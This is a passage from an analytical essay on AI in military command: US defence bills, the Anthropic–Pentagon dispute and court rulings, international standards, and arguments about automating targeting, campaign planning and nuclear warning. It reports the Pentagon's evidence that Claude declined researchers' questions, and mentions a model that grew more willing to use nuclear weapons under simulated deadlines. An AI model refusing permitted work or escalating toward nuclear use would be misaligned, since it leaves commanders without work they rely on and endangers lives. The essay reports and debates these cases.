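The Pentagon's operational testing office would check the systems against adaptive enemies in realistic conditions, and a central repository would collect failures and near misses. A proposed cut would reduce the testing office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave it without enough people to do this work. This text also contains the committee's ban on AI deciding a nuclear launch.

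The draft still supports military AI, largely endorsing autonomous weapons and urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. One section would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, similar to one that Hegseth ordered officials to prepare by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Another section, from Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon assess whether using AI erodes essential military skills.

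The record-keeping rule would probably improve accountability the most. Investigators could use the recorded data and logic behind each selection to tell whether the colonel ignored a warning or never received one. How much the rule would help with decision support depends on the final definition of a covered system. If that definition includes only weapons, Maven's lists could again fall outside it.

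The House version, which Arms Control Association describes as sparser, would have the Pentagon update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the full House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, after Democrats objected to the President's military actions against Iran and the size of the budget.

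The bill was not yet final in October, and it does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Congress often finishes this bill in the last weeks of the year, so its status could change quickly. The House and Senate must agree on one text, which might leave out the Senate's AI rules.

Some requirements are already law. According to the legal research group LawAI, the act for fiscal year 2026 created a steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI and ordered a standard method for assessing the models the Pentagon uses. These provisions deal more with how the department makes AI policy than with what a commander may do with an AI recommendation.

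### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who sets the limits

While Congress debated its rules, the AI supplier Anthropic tried to enforce its own. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Hegseth directed that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on the 26th.

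The next day, Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered it removed from the department's systems within 180 days.

Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence but argued that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model in an autonomous weapon, so the two sides were arguing about possible future uses.

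The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a tool that might refuse to work. It gave the court evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). A refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. NSPM-11 later made the principle policy for all suppliers by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system that forces rely on unless the government knows and approves.

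Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one designation because the statute concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and Anthropic had enforced its contract in good faith. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second statute covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, even without bad intent. It also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

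Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the statute as not covering "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The majority's reading seems very broad, since nearly every AI company trains its models to refuse something.

Lin's ruling still stood after the appeals decision, but the exclusion continues under the second statute. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case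 because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request appears to be public.

A commander needs to know before an operation what a tool will refuse to do, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights. But the law of armed conflict does not certify software, so a lawful use may still be one that the software cannot perform reliably. A supplier that knows its product's weaknesses is right to disclose them and may reasonably decline to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. A contract is a weak safeguard for a limit this important, since the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. A statute would bind every supplier and every later defense secretary, and voters could hold the legislators who passed it to account.

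The war against Iran began the day after Trump and Hegseth's announcement, and Central Command used Claude to help generate and rank targets for people to approve. This decision support was the most important military use of AI in 2026, but neither of Anthropic's two prohibitions covered it, and it was not part of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic objected to AI making the final decision to use force, and the Pentagon maintained that humans made it. Directive 3000.09 also largely does not cover decision support.

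### Other countries and international declarations

No treaty specifically governs AI in military decisions. The closest thing to a general rule is a United Nations General Assembly resolution of December 2024, which affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. It passed by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea voting against. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and this one leaves states to work out what the law requires.

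States have been discussing autonomous weapons for years. In September 2025, 42 states told a United Nations expert group that its draft text was ready to serve as a basis for negotiations. Two months later, the United States joined Russia in voting against a resolution on such weapons that 156 states supported. Secretary-General António Guterres wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he calls "morally repugnant". A ban would have little effect on software that recommends targets to a person.

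The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, have a wider scope that includes decision support. The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a call to action that both the United States and China endorsed. At Seoul in 2024, 61 countries supported a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, which was more specific still. Neither the United States nor China signed.

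The Cove, a professional education site of the Australian Army, compares several Western standards. Britain's rulebook on military AI requires "appropriate human oversight", while a broader Ministry of Defence policy speaks of meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain uses the campaigners' phrase but makes the degree of control depend on context, which brings it close to the American position.

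| Standard | What it requires | Legal force | Does it reach decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate levels of human judgement | Binds the Pentagon, which can revise it | Mostly no |
| US Senate committee draft | The same, with supervision, a means to intervene and records | None unless enacted | Depends on the final definitions |
| British rulebook, 2024 | Appropriate human oversight | Binds the Ministry of Defence | Yes |
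| NATO principles, 2021, revised 2024 | Appropriate judgement and care, and clear human responsibility | Political commitment | Yes, in general terms |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | Respect for international law at every stage | Recommendation | Yes, in general terms |

China's position is less strict than it sounds. In 2018 it told the United Nations talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined such weapons by five features, including that nobody can stop them once they start, that they kill regardless of circumstances, and that they learn beyond what people expect. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. The definition would exclude a drone with an off switch and the decision-making models that China's army has sought for its battalion and company commanders.

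## How high AI should go: the arguments

None of these standards sets a level of command above which armed forces must not use AI. Writers disagree about whether to set such a limit and where. Much of the argument comes from teachers at American war colleges, and little of it is based on measurement.

### Speed, human error and civilian lives

The argument from competition has three premises: rivals will automate their decisions, automation will make them faster, and the faster side will win. Hill and Gerras (2024), professors at the US Army War College, defend the first premise. Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations, so they have reason to replace soldiers with machines. Their leaders may also fear that their soldiers might turn against them, and autonomous systems would make them less dependent on those soldiers. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told Schogol that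 China, Russia, North Korea and Iran all aim to replace humans with AI. But his example was a weapon that fires when its sensor detects movement, which is weak evidence that any of these countries would let software run a campaign.

SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, finds that Chinese experts writing in technical journals also worry that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, intensify escalation and complicate accountability. Hill and Gerras reasonably answer that a government may share these worries and still automate because it fears that its rivals will.

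The premise that the faster side wins is weaker, at least high in the chain. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Suppose a drone operator takes ten seconds to decide to intercept a target and the flight takes five. Automating the decision cuts the total time by about two-thirds. But if a headquarters takes ten hours to decide to move a brigade and the move takes three days, cutting the decision to ten minutes saves only 12 percent. A hasty decision can also do more harm than the time saved is worth. In War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, two other War College teachers, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, warn that fast decisions can be tactically efficient yet strategically disastrous.

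Another argument for giving AI a larger role is that people make mistakes too. They tire, forget and get angry, and Gerras and Hill (2024) expect AI to surpass the intuition of even the most experienced commanders. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, agrees that stress and organisational pressure make human decisions less reliable, but adds that AI produces fabricated outputs and misclassifications of its own. Gerras and Hill propose testing whether AI can beat the best human experts in simulations of complex, uncertain battles. If it still failed after decades of well-funded effort, they say, the sceptics would be right. This test is reasonable for decisions that a simulator can represent well, but it would settle much less about a campaign or a crisis, where the result depends heavily on what the simulator's designer assumed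 about the enemy.

AI might also spare civilians. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* reports that Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, made this argument in 2021. He cited an analysis in which mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties it examined from American operations in Afghanistan. At that rate, software that prevented every such mistake would roughly halve civilian casualties per strike if nothing else changed. But a force could cancel that gain by striking more targets, so whether civilians benefit depends on commanders' priorities. Helen Toner of CSET, quoted by National Herald, says commanders want both lethal effects at scale and fewer unintended ones.

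### The chocolate factory

A more radical case for automation starts from the weakness of human approval. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, an earlier essay in the same 2024 series, Hill and Gerras borrow a scene from the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and her friend Ethel have to wrap chocolates passing on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they fall behind and start hiding chocolates in their mouths and hats. Their supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates got through and orders the belt to go faster.

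Hill and Gerras expect that in an intense war, sensors and drones will require more decisions than people can make, and that the officers who approve AI recommendations will improvise to clear the backlog. Some will bundle many recommendations into one approval, and others will accept each one without scrutiny. They may also change the software's settings without permission, for instance by asking for shorter summaries or letting it handle more cases by itself. A commander may still be pleased, because on paper a human will have approved everything.

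They conclude that AI systems able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. They suggest that a system designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than an officer with an AI adviser. They cite experiments by Shane Schweitzer and colleagues in which people judged job applicants less capable of complex thoughts and emotions when told that an algorithm had selected them. It would be disturbing if officers saw targets the same way, but nobody seems to have tested this.

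The account of the queue is convincing. If software sends 60 recommendations an hour and the reviewers can properly check 40, then 160 are waiting after an eight-hour shift. But the conclusion assumes that nobody can slow the flow of recommendations. This is true when missiles are already in the air. It is much less true of the essay's own example, the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target, because an army working through a list of tens of thousands of people largely sets its own pace and could send reviewers fewer names.

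The essay also blames tempo for deference to AI that occurs without it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame at the War College in July 2025 in which a team of staff officers asked a system running GPT-4o for a plan and got one that ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Nobody had asked them to decide in seconds, so a slower pace would not have cured their deference. Still, the players did find the flaw, and a system that acted on its own plan would have gone ahead. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, but Hill and Gerras offer little more for their own predictions.

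Commanders can also bundle decisions without losing control. A captain who allows a ship's guns to fire at any incoming missile for the next hour makes one decision that covers an unknown number of shots, but its terms are narrow. War on the Rocks notes that automated air defences already work this way, within limits that a person sets in advance. Hill and Gerras therefore have a strong case against asking people to approve every item when the tempo is high, but a much weaker one for removing people from decisions that could wait.

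### Lacey's war and Bradley's caution

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, thinks the limits set in advance will have to cover almost the whole war. In Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), he predicts that AI will entirely control the decisive early battles of conflicts after 2030, and that any country that keeps people in or even on the loop will lose. His forecast assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people, which he expects by 2035. Even without AGI, he thinks AI trained on the US military's recorded exercises and simulations will fight in much the same way.

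In the war Lacey describes, commanders and their staffs would do their work before the fighting, writing an intent that might run to tens of thousands of pages. Millions of agents would carry it out, moving drones between targets and rewriting their own software as they learned. Moral limits would apply only if someone had written them in. Officers would need to understand war better than any earlier generation did, because the decisive battles would be over before anyone could learn from them. People would still have to fight on the ground if the loser refused to give up, or if the AI failed when it encountered something outside its training data.

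Lacey reserves only the decision to start a war for humans. His reason is that false alarms have brought the world to the brink of nuclear war. But he would have military systems defend themselves without authorisation if the enemy attacks first. Software would have to judge whether an attack had begun, so a false alarm could still start a war without a human decision.

The line between starting a war and fighting one is also hard to maintain. In one of Lacey's examples, agents that suffer heavy losses in the Taiwan Strait might abandon operations there and look for better opportunities elsewhere. That could decide Taiwan's future, a choice a president would expect to make. Lacey's agents would also attack enemy satellites in the first seconds of a war. If some of those satellites were used to detect nuclear launches, the enemy might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

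In May 2026, Admiral Bradley, the special operations commander, called for a "reality check", saying that very few, if any, battlefield systems were using "true AI at the edge", meaning on the weapon or sensor itself, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026). He promised that a human would always be in the loop of the "delivery of violence", because machines "can't be held accountable". He added that no algorithm perfectly models a "black swan", an event without precedent.

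Bradley was talking mostly about current systems and Lacey about the 2030s, so they disagree less than it seems. Bradley also sees a future for AI-driven targeting, provided that people can be confident where the force will land. White and Schogol (2026) report in *AI in special operations will always have 'a human in the loop'* that he traced this requirement back to the first person who threw a stone from a sling. A well-tested autonomous weapon might meet it, but the weapon would also choose its target, which a stone does not, and that is the better reason for keeping a person involved. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, draws the line there, accepting AI that supports the kill chain but not AI that controls it.

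Bradley's promise covers only the last step. That same spring, an analyst at his command circulated the false report about the Chinese ship. People would have carried out the boarding, and a human would have been in the loop throughout.

### Spread, feedback, responsibility and skill

The simplest argument for keeping AI low in the chain is that errors higher up spread further. Mislabeling a warehouse may lead to one wrong strike, while wrongly believing that the enemy will abandon a city can misdirect an entire army. This is usually true, but the analyst who misidentified the ship's cargo was far from the top, and the mistake still nearly caused a clash between two nuclear powers. How far an error spreads depends on how many later decisions rely on it, so an error in software that every headquarters uses can spread widely even from the lowest rank.

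Feedback also becomes scarcer higher up the chain of command. An air-defence crew can practise on hundreds of targets and learn at once whether it hit them, while a general may command one campaign in a career, and historians may still be arguing about it decades later. Wilcox and Metcalf cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions since the Korean War and found no meaningful pattern. With so few new cases, an armed force could rely on a model's bad advice for years without finding out, though one can object that scarce feedback handicaps generals at least as much as machines.

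Wilcox and Metcalf go further and claim that generative AI by its nature cannot reason about situations without precedent. Their evidence is an exercise on 1 July 2025 in which student strategists drafted an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. The students left out Taiwan until the facilitator pointed it out, and the model never prompted them to consider it. One exercise with a model that is now old is far too little evidence for this claim, especially since the students missed Taiwan too. The exercise is better evidence that a model may overlook the same things as its users.

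The argument from responsibility is that someone must answer for a decision, and nobody can properly answer for a choice they do not understand. White and Schogol quote an early form of this argument from a 1979 IBM manual: a computer can never be held accountable, so it must never make a management decision.

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, argue that a commander does not have to understand a plan before acting on it. In 1863, General Ulysses Grant decided to abandon his supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman expected disaster but did his part, and the city fell. Hill and Blair think the most creative AI strategies will be the hardest to understand. They compare these strategies to a move by the program AlphaGo that masters of the board game Go first took for a mistake.

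The Vicksburg example supports the opposite view at least as well. Sherman did not understand the plan, but Grant did, and Grant was responsible for it. If a commander follows an AI plan that nobody can explain, no one responsible for the plan understands it. AlphaGo had also been proven in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, while a new war strategy has no such record.

Instead of explanations, Hill and Blair want agreement between AI systems that different teams have built independently. Artillery units already fire only when separate calculations match. If the systems disagreed, a person would investigate. This would catch many errors, but only if the systems tend to make different ones, and current language models often do not:

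- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random choice. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their errors.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly.

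Suppose two models each get 10 percent of such multiple-choice questions wrong. If their mistakes were independent, the second would repeat about 3 percent of the first one's errors. If the second instead failed on half of the questions the first got wrong, and chose the same wrong option in 60 percent of those cases, it would repeat 30 percent of the first one's errors.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such results depend on the baseline. Two models that both fail on hard questions will look alike even if neither influenced the other. Why the models fail together hardly matters to a commander, who most needs a second opinion on hard questions. The method would work better with different kinds of systems, such as a language model and a physics simulation of the same river crossing.

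The remaining argument concerns skill. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) discuss what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to take in a whole situation at a glance. They argue that officers acquire this ability through practice and lose it when they defer to software, and that a staff's views become less varied when its members use the same models. They don't measure either effect. Armed forces have given up many skills without regret, and perhaps officers will use the time they save to practise harder ones.

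Officers learn the harder skills partly by doing the easier work, so giving that work to AI could weaken their training. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* proposes using AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while keeping most of the people who coordinate it and answer for it. That seems sensible for the first few years, but a colonel who can see at once that a fuel estimate is wrong probably wrote many such estimates as a captain. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director quoted in Mondo's *Jezivo upozorenje bivšeg šefa CIA*, expects AI staff officers within about four years. If they take over a captain's work in 2030, the army may not notice the loss of skill until around 2050, when those captains would be generals.

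Wilcox and Metcalf suggest that planners think a problem through before asking the AI, and stop using it whenever they no longer understand their own plan. These habits would reduce over-reliance and preserve some skill, but a headquarters under pressure would probably drop them first.

### Whether rank is the right measure

Several of these arguments depend only loosely on rank. Feedback can be scarce in a small unit that faces a new weapon, and an error made at any level can spread. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, proposes that human authority should vary with tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation. People would approve each commitment where escalation is a danger, and supervise where speed matters more. This is more flexible than a fixed ceiling, but Annett gives no rule for deciding when the risk of escalation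 should outweigh tempo.

Four more concrete measures can be set beside rank:

- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can undo the result, and whether waiting would do equally lasting harm.
- **Time available:** how long the enemy or the situation allows, ignoring deadlines that a headquarters has set for itself.
- **Ease of checking:** whether a person can test the answer against separate evidence without redoing all the work.
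- **Quality of data:** whether there are enough recent and reliable observations of similar cases.

The case for giving AI a larger role is stronger when its output is easy to check and the data are good, and weaker when the result is irreversible. Lack of time can support either a larger or a smaller role, because it makes human review impractical but also means that nobody will catch the software's mistakes.

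| Decision | Level | Reversibility | Time available | Ease of checking | Quality of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting down an incoming missile | Tactical | None, and waiting can also kill | Seconds or minutes | Low at the time, high in earlier tests | Good on its path, weaker on whether it is a missile |
| Approving a target list | Tactical or operational | None after a strike | Minutes for a moving launcher, weeks for a building | High for some entries, low for others | Uneven and often old |
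| Choosing a campaign plan | Operational | High until forces move | Days or weeks | High for fuel and distance, low for the enemy's response | Fair on friendly forces, poor on the enemy's intentions |
| Responding to a nuclear warning | Strategic | None after a launch | Minutes | Possible with a second kind of sensor, but not for intent | No real attacks to learn from |

Missile defence suits automation, as its low rank suggests. A missile's path follows physical laws, crews can test the system many times, and holding fire is dangerous if the missile is real. The main risk is hitting a friendly aircraft, as in the Patriot shootdowns. Commanders can reduce this risk by allowing automatic fire only where and when no friendly aircraft should be flying.

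A strike on one person is a low-level decision, but it is irreversible, so rank is a poor guide to how much human oversight targeting needs. White and Schogol cite a Los Angeles Times report about a 62-year-old former Hezbollah fighter in Lebanon who by then had an administrative role rebuilding a village. Israeli AI systems tracked him, and a drone strike overseen by human operators killed him outside his family home. The tracking was evidently accurate, but better tracking could not resolve the legal question of whether he was still a lawful target in his new role. For someone like him, or for a building that has stood for decades, a person should make that judgement using separate evidence, since a day's delay usually does little harm. A launcher about to move leaves less time, and a commander might accept a quicker check in open desert than in a town.

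A campaign plan is decided at a higher level than most strikes, but it leaves more room for AI. A draft harms no one, the staff may have weeks to study it, and officers can check distances, fuel and ammunition against their own records. The software could therefore do much of the drafting and arithmetic. Its forecasts of the enemy should count for much less, as in the invented attack on Arlen. The extra time helps only if the staff use it to study the draft, and a team that sees the AI's plan first may spend that time defending it. There is less room for AI once troops move, because an army that has crossed a river cannot easily go back.

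Nuclear warning, like missile defence, depends on radar and may leave only minutes to respond. But a nuclear missile fired in response to a false alarm could start a nuclear war, whereas an interceptor would usually just be wasted. Software could still help to catch false alarms, but the shortage of time is a poor reason to let it recommend a launch, especially as deadlines made one model much more willing to use nuclear weapons in simulations. Governments can do more to ease the shortage of time itself. A country with submarines that would survive a first strike can wait until it knows whether the warning was real, so its leaders have less need for a machine that decides quickly.

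The four measures do not entirely replace rank, which is still useful for deciding who may authorise an action. A democracy, for example, has good reason to leave the decision to go to war to people its voters can remove from office, even if software could judge the case for war better than any cabinet. The four measures are a better guide to how much of the preparation software should do, but people have to apply them honestly, and a headquarters that wants to use AI can always claim that it had no time to check.
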